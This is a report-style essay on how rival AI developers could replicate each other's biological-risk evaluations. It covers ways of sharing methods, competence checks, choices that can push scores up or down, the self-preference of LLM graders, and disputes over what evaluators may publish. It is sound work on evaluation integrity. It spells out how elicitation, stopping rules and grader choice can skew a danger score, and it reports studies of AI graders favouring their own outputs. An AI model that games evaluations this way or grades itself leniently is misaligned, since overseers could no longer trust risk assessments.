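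Withholding harmless details is another sign, especially when competitors have published the same ones. The range of a scale, the number of questions and the number of attempts would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Developers can publish even dangerous questions in partly redacted form, as OpenAI did with some examples in 2024. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this approach because readers can still see how difficult a question is without the pathogen's name.

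Readers can also check whether a developer describes its methods fully when a result is reassuring but cites security when a result is worrying. A developer that does this is basing its judgment of what is sensitive on the result. Its security claims would be more convincing if it listed the sensitive items before the test. Charnock and colleagues, writing about embedded evaluators, recommend that a developer give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. Unlike a general appeal to security, a reason such as "this file names a weakness we have not yet fixed" can be checked later.

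Some gaps have ordinary explanations. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from many teams. An employee may have forgotten to include the confidence intervals. The easiest way to find out is to ask for them, since a company that left them out by accident has little reason to refuse.

### Four ways to share the methods

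The companies could choose among several arrangements, each of which gives someone a different opportunity to influence or conceal the result.

| Arrangement | What stays protected | What someone could still hide | Who gains power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full handover | Only what the contract covers | The developer's best prompts; how hard the competitor tried | The competitor |
| Developer runs the test while the competitor watches | Prompts and software that the developer keeps off the screen | A weaker set-up than the original; earlier runs | The developer |
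| Neutral party holds both sides' methods | Each company's methods from the other | Anything a company does not deposit; the neutral party's own mistakes | The neutral party |
| Disclosure in stages | Whatever the companies never reach | Faults that only the later stages would reveal | The company that can better afford to stop |

In a full handover, the developer sends the competitor everything in the first table and gives it access to the right version of the model. The competitor then runs and scores the test itself. This allows the most faithful replication, and the competitor's staff may notice faults nobody thought to look for.

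A contract could limit the damage. For embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as restricting what they can take away, keeping them apart from unrelated work, and requiring cooling-off periods. A competitor would find these terms harder to accept, because the people qualified to replicate a biological test are probably the people who test its own models. If they had to stay away from those models for six months, the company might have nobody left to test them. If they went straight back, they would still remember any effective prompts they had seen. Full handover therefore makes most sense when there is little to protect, as with a public question set and an open-weight model.

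If the developer runs the test while the competitor watches, the competitor should choose a random sample of questions by number and decide when each run begins. The developer's staff enter the prompts on their own machines, and the competitor sees the answers as they appear. If the scoring rules are too sensitive to share, an outside biologist can mark the answers. This procedure would reveal an invented score or careless marking. It would be much less likely to reveal under-elicitation, because staff who used the model clumsily the first time would probably do the same again.

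The competitor could partly correct for this by proposing changes, such as more attempts or an extra search tool, which the developer would have to try and report. The competitor would still have to guess what the original set-up lacked. Without a record of the software and model version, it also could not be sure it was watching the same test.

A neutral party can check for under-elicitation without making either company reveal its methods to the other. The developer gives the neutral party its questions, scoring rules, prompts and software, and the competitor provides the elicitation methods it thinks would work best. The neutral party then runs both sets of methods on the same model and the same questions. If the developer's methods produce a score of 40% and the competitor's produce 55%, the developer has underestimated its model. If the scores are 40% and 41%, the competitor has much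 less reason to suspect under-elicitation.

The public then has to rely on the neutral party's word. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on outside access, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, so the company was vouching for its own unpublished tests. In a replication, the neutral party should vouch for the results instead. It should state which model version it used, whether it ran the software itself and whether anything it left out affects the conclusion. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and a neutral party could do the same.

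The neutral party may also use one company's tools less well than the other's, and the effect on the scores would look like a difference between the methods. Each company could send an engineer to answer questions about its own tools, as long as the engineer did not see the other company's files or the scores.

The two companies could disclose information in stages, starting with the least sensitive and continuing only if their scores still differ by more than an agreed margin. The stages could follow three levels of detail that Charnock and colleagues describe for a developer's internal evaluations. At the lowest level, the developer makes brief statements about its test runs. At the middle level, it describes its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the highest, it hands over full reports and red-teaming transcripts. The competitor would disclose matching information about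 its own attempt at each stage.

Before starting, each company should publish a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. *Evaluation Cards* lists such commitments as one way to support a result when full publication is impossible. The hash lets someone check later that a company did not rewrite its prompts or scoring rules after seeing the competitor's. Someone also has to compare the files with the logs, because the hash does not show that the company used those files in the original test.

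The main weakness of sharing in stages is that a company can stop when the next stage would embarrass it, or as soon as it has learned what it wanted. A third party could reduce the temptation to stop by collecting both companies' files for every stage in advance and releasing each pair simultaneously. Agreement at an early stage can also be misleading, because both companies may have made the same mistake.

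Staged disclosure also takes time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Companies could not negotiate each stage in a week, so they would need to agree on the terms before the model was ready.

A neutral party is usually the best choice for private biological tests. This option keeps hazardous material away from the competitor and can still reveal under-elicitation, which watching the developer probably would not. The competitor contributes its elicitation skill but gives up control of the verdict, where its conflict of interest would do the most harm. If no neutral party has enough skill or access, staged disclosure is a reasonable second choice.

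### A competence check on harmless tasks

Before seeing any sensitive tasks, the replicator should show that it can use the model properly by reproducing the developer's score on harmless ones. CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. Without this check, a low score on the biological test may only mean that the replicator failed to elicit the model's full capabilities.

The developer and the replicator first choose tasks, such as ordinary questions about laboratory methods, that use the same tools and answer format as the biological test. The developer shares its score on these tasks, the number of runs and its settings. Before the replicator runs the tasks, both sides agree how close its score must come to the developer's.

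Chance alone will produce some difference between the developer's score and the replicator's. Suppose the developer scored 80% on 200 harmless questions and every answer is an independent draw. If two equally competent teams each ran the questions once, their scores would be within about 8 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A replicator that scored 65% would almost certainly have a fault in its set-up, but one that scored 75% would pass even if a real fault had cost it 5 points. If both teams ran the questions five times, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points, and the check would usually catch a 5-point fault. Repeating harmless questions costs little, so a single run is hard to justify.

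The tasks also have to be harder without the developer's methods. If a model scores 80% with or without its search tool, a replicator could pass with the tool broken. A better check uses tasks on which the model scores, for example, 80% with the developer's tools and 60% without them, and requires the replicator to reproduce both scores. A replicator that gets 60% both times knows that its tools are not working.

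Once the replicator passes the check on harmless tasks, it should lock its settings and record any later change. Otherwise, a competitor could pass and then make less effort on the biological tasks, or keep adjusting its prompts until it got the score it wanted. The developer could also abuse the check by rejecting repeated attempts until the model had gone on sale. The agreement should therefore set the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance, and name a third party to settle disputes.

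Harmless questions seldom trigger refusals or filters, so a replicator can pass a check that uses them and still encounter safeguards that the developer had switched off for the original test. The developer should therefore report how many of the sensitive questions its model refused. If the developer recorded 2 refusals and the replicator gets 40, they are probably testing different versions of the model.

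## Running and scoring the replication

A replicator that has the developer's methods and has passed the check on harmless tasks must still make many decisions when it runs and scores the sensitive tasks. Each decision can change the result, even if no one invents or alters an answer. In this table, a high score means the model looks dangerous.

| Choice | To get a high score | To get a low score |
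|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Keep improving the prompts | Stop at the first prompt that works at all |
| Attempts | Allow many and count any success | Allow one |
| Tools | Add search and software that suit the model | Leave them out, or supply ones the model handles badly |
| Refusals | Rephrase and retry, or drop the question | Count every refusal as a wrong answer |
| Exclusions | Drop questions the model failed as faulty | Drop questions the model passed as too easy |
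| Grader | Pick a lenient one | Pick a strict one |
| Stopping point | Stop after a good run | Stop after a bad run |

A competitor that wants to alarm its rival's customers would favor the middle column, and one that wants to call the rival's model weak would favor the right column. In an uplift study, a tester who wants a large difference between the groups can also train the AI group better or give the group without AI a worse place to work.

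### How far a single choice can move a score

The number of attempts allowed per question can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly on each attempt. It will average 20% on such questions with one attempt, but 89% with ten independent attempts if any correct answer counts. If only its most common answer counts, the extra attempts may not help at all. The right rule depends on the attacker the test is meant to represent. Ten guesses are much more useful to someone who can check them than to a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

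A model's score also depends on how the replicator counts refusals. If a model refuses 40 of 200 questions and gets 96 of the other 160 right, it scores 60% when the replicator drops the refusals and 48% when it counts them as wrong. Both figures are accurate, but the lower one reflects safeguards as well as capability, and the higher one measures capability on the full set only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. A replicator that can't get a version of the model without safeguards should report both.

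Question sets contain mistakes, so a replicator needs some freedom to drop questions. But if a model answered 100 of 200 questions correctly, dropping ten it got wrong raises its score to 52.6%, and dropping ten it got right lowers it to 47.4%. Whoever decides which questions are faulty should therefore do so without seeing the model's answers. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, a checklist of researchers' discretionary choices, warns that researchers can hide exclusions by not reporting them.

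Stopping a test at a convenient moment can also produce a false result. Suppose a tester compares two equally capable models after every 40 questions, up to five times, and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant. The tester would find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Accumulating evidence across studies* lists adding data until a result becomes significant as a questionable research practice, and argues that using consistent methods across studies protects against the false findings such practices produce. A company that tests every new release by the same rules has less chance to fit the rules to the model.

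### A disputed failure to replicate

Psychologists have argued about this problem for years. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, point out that even replicators with nothing to sell have a stake in the result, because a failed replication gets more attention than a successful one. They call a replicator's discretion over design and analysis "replicator degrees of freedom".

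A study led by Bryan found that people who answered survey questions about "being a voter" were more likely to vote than those asked about "voting". Gerber and colleagues repeated the study with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. But they ran it before the August 2014 primary elections in three states, and nearly half of those contests had only one candidate. Bryan and colleagues argue that people care less about being a voter when there is little to decide.

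Gerber's team then ran a second replication around more prominent elections, with 3,078 people, and again reported no effect. This time Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data. The replicators' main analysis included 95 control variables, many of them largely redundant, which made the result depend heavily on a small share of the participants. Bryan and colleagues ran 1,200 versions of the analysis, including some they considered poor. The median estimate was a 2.9 percentage point increase in turnout, and 42% of the versions were statistically significant, more than would be likely by chance. The versions with the replicators' exact set of controls gave much lower estimates than any others.

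Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not impartial, and some of their choices were convenient too. They used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so need less evidence to reach significance. Their simplest analysis, of people surveyed the day before the election, gave a p-value of 0.036, but the more common two-tailed test would give about 0.07, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. They reply that the original study had already predicted the direction. A draft response, Replication Index's *christopher j bryan claims replicators p hack to get non significant results* (2019), calls their paper an attack on valuable replication work and accuses Bryan of manipulating the analysis of his original results.

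The dispute leaves it unclear how well the wording works, but two competent teams drew opposite main conclusions from the same data. As in drug trials, registering a plan in advance may not prevent this, and Bryan and colleagues say the same. A company that wanted a rival's model to look weak could register a plan to use one prompt and one attempt, and follow it exactly.

They also describe a replication that hardly tested anything. In the original study, charity fundraising letters drew donations from 11.8% of participants. The replicators sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients gave, which was too few to tell whether one message worked better than another. An uplift study in which participants rarely opened the AI model would have the same flaw.

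### Picking one configuration out of five

A tester can also move a score by trying several configurations, such as different prompts, and reporting only one. If a test has 200 questions and the model's true accuracy is 50%, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the tester tries five equally good configurations with independent errors, the best of the five scores will be, on average, about 4 points above the true accuracy and the worst about 4 points below it.

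If the tester reports the best configuration for one of two equal models and the worst for the other, the models will appear about 8 points apart, at roughly 54% and 46%, even though both scores come from real runs.

Reporting only the best run matters even when there is no second model to compare, if the score is close to a capability threshold. If the developer's policy set the threshold at 53%, this model would cross it by luck about one time in five on a single run, and about two times in three if the tester reported the best of five runs.

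Real errors are less independent than this because all five configurations are tested on the same questions. If many of those questions happen to suit the model, all five scores rise together, and choosing the best adds less. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, the selection moves each score by about 3 points, and the two equal models appear about 6 points apart.

A replicator can reasonably look for the best configuration, since configurations usually differ in quality and a determined attacker would look for a good one. But using the same answers both to choose the configuration and to score it biases the score. Choosing the configuration on 100 questions and scoring it on the other 100 removes this bias but raises the standard error to 5 points.

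### Graders that favour their own family

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but someone has to judge open-ended ones. Testers increasingly give this work to AI models, because experts are slow and expensive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined eight recent models as graders, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which.

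All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. The quality of the answers cannot explain this, because all the models ranked the same text. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

A replicator might avoid using the tested model as its own grader but still choose a closely related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight model families without letting any model grade its own answers. Each family still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders.

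Strict marking rules don't remove AI graders' bias toward their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had AI graders judge code against tests whose results a computer could verify. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models, though these mistakes were rare because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The ratio for the other eleven graders ranged from 0.8 to 6. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, which is as large as the gain from picking the best of five configurations.

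Some of the apparent favouritism may be random error. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, and could prefer its own wrong answer largely by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. But random choices alone are unlikely to explain Ansari and colleagues' findings. Such choices would lower strong models' rankings of themselves as well as raise weak models' rankings of themselves, yet all eight models erred in their own favour.

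The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in OpenAI's GPT models and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in weaker Claude models, and one small Llama model was biased against itself. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down their creators' controversies, tested its grader models for bias toward their own companies and found no significant effect for any of seven companies. A replicator should therefore measure its own graders' bias on harmless answers instead of assuming a standard correction.

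In a biological risk evaluation, a higher score makes a model look more dangerous. If Anthropic used Claude to grade an OpenAI model, Claude would be more likely to score it too low than too high. This could lead the public to underestimate a real danger, though it would not help Anthropic portray its competitor as reckless.

Graders have improved in other respects. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their older models picked a different winner in 55% of cases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026 and found that order changed at most 6% of verdicts beyond what chance would explain. Emotional wording still swayed these newer graders, and they often stopped choosing the better answer when it contained padding or an invented citation. The tone and length of a model's answers can therefore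 affect its marks, whichever model family the grader belongs to.

### Why hiding the names often fails

Hiding the models' names from graders takes little effort and removes one source of bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Without labels, the models did not favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

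Hiding the models' names achieves much less with ordinary answers, which do have a style. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the preference of 1.22 places appeared with the names hidden, and revealing them on a subset of the questions weakened it by about a tenth of a place. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, explain that leading models can tell their own unlabelled answers from other models'. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but it came back when Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the differences in style more completely. They suggest that models recognise their own work at several levels of meaning, so an answer's content, as well as its wording, may reveal which model wrote it.

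Rewriting is also risky in biology, where changing one technical word can make a correct answer wrong. A replicator that rewrites answers should have an expert compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

Human graders can recognise models too. A biologist who uses Claude every day may know how it lays out answers, how long they usually are or how it expresses doubt. The replicator can test for this by asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models, 70 correct guesses out of 100 would be far more than the 50 expected by chance. The report should then state that the blinding failed and say whether graders gave higher marks to the answers they attributed to a particular company.

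Participants in an uplift study are even harder to blind. They know whether they have an AI model, and those without one may get discouraged or try harder to compensate. A trial that compares two companies' models could put both behind the same plain screen, but regular users may recognise the style, and a model may give its name if asked. A participant who believes one product is better may also persist with it longer. Laboratory samples have no writing style, so staff can score them blind, as they did in Active Site's trial. This protects the scoring from bias, but it cannot correct for differences in how hard the participants tried.

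### Remedies and what they cost

| Weakness | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven elicitation | The same budget of staff time, attempts and computing for each model | Equal hours do not bring equal skill |
| Selected configurations | Report all of them | More runs, and some exposure of methods |
| Graders who know the models' names | Hide names from human and AI graders | Style can still identify a model |
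| Graders that favour their own family | Use graders from several developers | More companies may handle hazardous answers |
| Late exclusions and convenient stopping | A neutral observer who records each decision | Delay, and few qualified people |

In a strict replication, the replicator should first match the effort the competitor put into the original test. If the replicator also tests its own model for comparison, it should put equal effort into both, such as 40 staff hours, 20 configurations and ten attempts per question for each model. Equal effort still favours the replicator's model, because its engineers already know it, unless the competitor supplies the best set-up for its own.

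Bryan and colleagues recommend exposing selective reporting by running every reasonable version of an analysis and publishing the whole range of results. They suggest that replicators consult the original researchers beforehand and include the versions on which the two sides disagree. For an AI test, combining three prompts, two search settings (with and without a search tool), two attempt limits (one and ten), two rules for refusals and two graders would produce 48 results. The replicator would need only six sets of model runs, because it could get the other results by rescoring the same answers. It should still name one of the 48 as the main result in advance, because otherwise each company will quote the version it likes best.

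A panel of graders from different developers reduces favouritism but does not end it, as Pombal and colleagues found with a majority vote among five model families. They also found that the graders' accuracy mattered more than their variety. The replicator also has to fix the panel's make-up before the test, because Awuni and colleagues found that changing it altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

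The rule for combining the graders' scores also matters. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used graders from OpenAI and Google and took the lower of their two scores for each example, so that neither could inflate the result. This rule is sensible when a high score is an achievement, but in a test for danger it would tend to hide a problem, because a lower score suggests less risk. A replicator should publish each grader's score separately and have experts mark the answers on which the graders disagree. To avoid sending hazardous answers to several companies, it can run open-weight graders on its own machines, although these may be less accurate.

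A neutral observer can make decisions that the rules don't cover. The observer would log every run, including abandoned ones, and rule on exclusions without seeing the scores. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes a stronger measure, in which the organisers hired independent laboratories to carry out the replications in order to remove self-interest. The paper acknowledges the objection that the original researchers may have skills nobody else has. Using an observer partly avoids this problem because the skilled team still runs the test.

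An observer can't easily judge how hard a competitor tried. The log may show that its engineers tested 20 prompts, as agreed, but not whether they wanted any to work. A back-check by a second team with the same budget would reveal more.

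## Explaining a disagreement and publishing it

When a replicator's score differs from the developer's, bias by the company with more to gain should be the last explanation considered, though people are quick to suspect it. Careful teams can get different scores by chance, or because they tested different versions of the model, used it differently, or marked its answers differently. They can also draw different conclusions from the same score. A company's interests could have influenced nearly all of these, so nobody can tell whether they mattered before finding out what caused the gap.

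### What to check, and in what order

A sensible order follows the test itself, from the model to its answers, the marks and the conclusion.

1. Chance. Work out how far apart two equally good runs would usually fall on a test of this size.
2. Model version and safeguards. Compare the version identifiers and the number of refusals.
3. Elicitation. Have one team run the test again with the other team's prompts, tools and settings.
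4. Scoring. Have each team mark the other's saved answers.
5. Interpretation. Ask each team what score would have changed its conclusion.
6. Motive. Take the choices that turned out to matter, and ask who made them and what results they had already seen.

A 2025 leaderboard dispute shows why anyone explaining a disagreement should check the model version early and consider motives late. Meta had submitted a different version of its Llama 4 model, optimised for human preference, to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. Anyone who tried to reproduce the ranking with another version could have failed without making a mistake. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”* reports that researchers from Cohere and several universities then accused the leaderboard of favouring large developers such as Meta, Google and OpenAI. LM Arena, which runs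 the leaderboard, denied this and listed what it called factual errors in the researchers' paper. Cohere competes with those developers, which is a good reason to check the paper carefully, but it is better to start with the alleged errors than with Cohere's motives.

The elicitation check takes longer when the model uses tools or works with other models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a whole system or several agents, instead of one model, adds many more sources of variance.

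Two teams can still interpret the results differently when everything else matches. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Two honest teams could likewise agree on a model's score in a biological evaluation but disagree about how much laboratory skill an attacker would still need.

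### A 14-point gap

In this invented example, a developer reports that its model answered 62% of 200 biology questions correctly. A rival runs the same questions and gets 48%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards above 55%, so the two results would lead to different decisions.

If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 14-point gap is nearly three times that. Two equally good runs would differ by at least this much about once in 200 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

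The version identifiers match, and the model refused three questions in one run and four in the other, so a difference in safeguards is unlikely. Both teams use the same marking program. The rival then repeats the test, changing only the elicitation to match the developer's, and the model scores 60%. The difference in elicitation therefore accounts for 12 of the 14 points, and the remaining 2 are well within the margin of error.

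The 12 points are an estimate with a standard error of 4.9, so the true effect of the elicitation could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. A better calculation narrows this range, because the two teams used the same questions and their samples were therefore not independent. Some of those questions are easy for the model under any set-up and some are hard. The formula above counts that variation as noise, although it affects both scores in the same way.

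A paired test removes this noise by using only the questions on which the runs differed. Suppose the developer's run got 40 questions right that the rival's first run got wrong, and the rival's run got 12 right that the developer's got wrong. If the set-ups were equally good, those 52 questions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least this uneven would happen about once in 8,000 tries. Pairing also reduces the standard error of the gap from 4.9 points to about 3.5.

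The remaining 2 points amount to a net difference of four questions. Even if the runs disagreed on only four questions and the developer's run got all of them right, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight, so there is no need to look for a further cause.

Pairing requires the result for every question, which a company may not want to give a competitor. A neutral party can do the calculation and publish only the totals. Uplift studies can't be paired this way, because a repeat of a trial like Active Site's would use different people.

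The example shows that the rival under-elicited the model on its first attempt, but not that it did so deliberately. The rival would get 48% if its search tool failed unnoticed, if its engineers were new to the model, or if they deliberately stopped at a mediocre prompt. The rival's interests don't show whether it was deliberate either, because a low score can make a competitor's product look weak or safe.

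The rival's logs might show whether the disagreement came from bias or an accident. If the rival had left out an earlier run at 59%, that would be selective reporting and real evidence of bias. A log full of error messages from the search tool would suggest an accident. The rival also tried the developer's set-up and reported a result that made its own first attempt look bad, which counts in its favour.

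The developer can also test the explanation by running the rival's original set-up. If it gets about 48% as well, the set-up was the problem. If it gets 60%, the rival's staff probably made a mistake in running a sound set-up.

If the developer refuses to share its elicitation methods, the rival cannot explain the gap between their scores. It should report that the gap is unexplained, without claiming that the developer's score was too high. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

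### Why agreement can mislead too

If the rival had got 61% on its first attempt, most readers would have taken the developer's result as confirmed. The match would have been good evidence that the developer ran its test properly, but little evidence that the test itself was good, because a strict replication reproduces any flaws in the questions.

Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they would not make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a neutral tester's "safe" verdict lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 30% to 9%. A second "safe" verdict, from an equally good tester whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would lower it to about 2%. If the second tester makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 9%.

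Real teams probably fall between these extremes. The few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of AI companies, and the two groups often share social networks and ideas about risk. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". For example, two teams might both assume that an attacker would work alone, so neither would test how much the model helps a group.

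Competing companies can also share an interest in an evaluation's result. If two competitors agree that current models give novices little help, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a finding that costs them both money.

One way to look for a shared blind spot is to give both teams a model with a known ability, such as a harmless laboratory skill it was deliberately taught. If both teams miss the skill, their agreement about dangerous skills is weak evidence. A third team of working biologists with no background in AI evaluation would also help, although they would need support with elicitation.

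### Who may decide what gets published

Once the companies have explained their disagreement, or failed to, someone has to decide what the public may read. These arrangements can be combined.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a finding | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review for errors and hazards | Nobody, except to remove hazardous details | Catches mistakes and dangerous details | Pressure to soften the wording |
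| Veto | Whoever holds it | A nervous developer may grant more access | Unwelcome results disappear |
| Parallel reports | Nobody | Neither company needs the other's consent | Two accounts and no explanation of the gap |
| Neutral adjudicator | The adjudicator | Settles disputes over facts and redactions | The public must trust its judgement |
| Confidential notice to government | Officials, once they have it | Warns people who can act without spreading the hazard | Officials may do nothing |

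Prior review can change a report even when the company has no veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

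A rival worried about retaliation could soften its report in the same way. Review comments should therefore be in writing, and an outsider should be able to see them later. The developer should be able to correct factual errors within a fixed period, such as ten working days. A biosecurity specialist who works for neither company should decide what is hazardous, since a developer could otherwise label an embarrassing result a hazard.

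OpenAI and Anthropic chose parallel reports in 2025, each publishing its findings about the other's models on its own blog (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Parallel reports suit competitors because neither can suppress the other's findings. They work badly for a disputed replication unless the companies also publish a joint page of agreed facts. Without that page, the developer in the invented example could announce 62% and the rival 48%, and neither would have to mention the run that explained the difference.

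Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over findings to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work and are paid from a common fund. They borrow the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an independent expert review of a financial firm. A separate arbitration authority would make binding decisions about access. The company could respond to the findings and propose corrections, the evaluator would retest, and the record would show anything left unresolved. Most of these bodies don't exist yet, so two companies would have to name their own adjudicator in the contract, before either knew the result.

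If an adjudicator publishes only its verdict, it settles the dispute but others learn little from it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She works at METR but was giving her own views, and she was writing about loss of control over AI, where methods are less settled. Some biological evidence is too dangerous to publish, but her argument still applies to harmless details such as sample sizes and the number of attempts.

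Confidential notice makes sense when a replication finds something too dangerous to describe in public, but its value depends on the officials who receive it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. Groups on the left and right were also asking the Trump administration to publish its own AI security framework. A replicator that notified only the US government could leave other countries uninformed, and the public could not tell whether anyone had acted. The public report should at least state who received the notice and when.

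### The 2026 dispute over evaluators' reports

Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of evaluators inside AI companies. Reuters originally reported these tensions in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026). Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

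The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having the companies' own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A peer company's staff could hardly meet the second condition, since they already work for another developer.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

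The claim about strict control comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In the story, Rumman Chowdhury says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". She also co-wrote the paper with Kalkar, so her comments and the paper are not independent warnings.

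The terms that followed are better than a general veto, at least for METR. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI agreed similar terms with Apollo Research, one of the assessors it named in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

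That right to explain would be valuable in a biological replication. Suppose an employee mentions that an unpublished run of the test scored much higher. The replicator could not report the score on the employee's word alone, but it could report that the developer had declined to confirm information about earlier runs, so readers would know that something was missing.

In these negotiations, the dispute moved from the findings to the evidence behind them. In its November report on Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other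 developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly if a competitor were writing the report. But without the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

### What the public summary must contain

If the questions, prompts and answers have to stay secret, most readers will see only the public summary. It should cover at least the following points, filled in here for the invented example.

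| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Each party's stake | The rival sells a competing model. The developer needs costlier safeguards above 55%. |
| Access | Same model version, safeguards off, ten days. The developer supplied its elicitation after the first run. |
| Range of results | Developer: 62% (95% interval 55–69%). Rival: 48% (41–55%), then 60% (53–67%) with the developer's elicitation. |
| Unresolved differences | Why the first attempt fell short, and whether an attacker would find the better set-up. |
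| Effect of redactions | Questions, prompts and answers withheld. A neutral reader says they do not change the conclusion. |

The summary can attribute 12 points to elicitation without naming the technique, which protects the developer's trade secrets and gives attackers no instructions. It should also separate planned tests from anything the team tried afterwards, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and apply the result only to the version tested.

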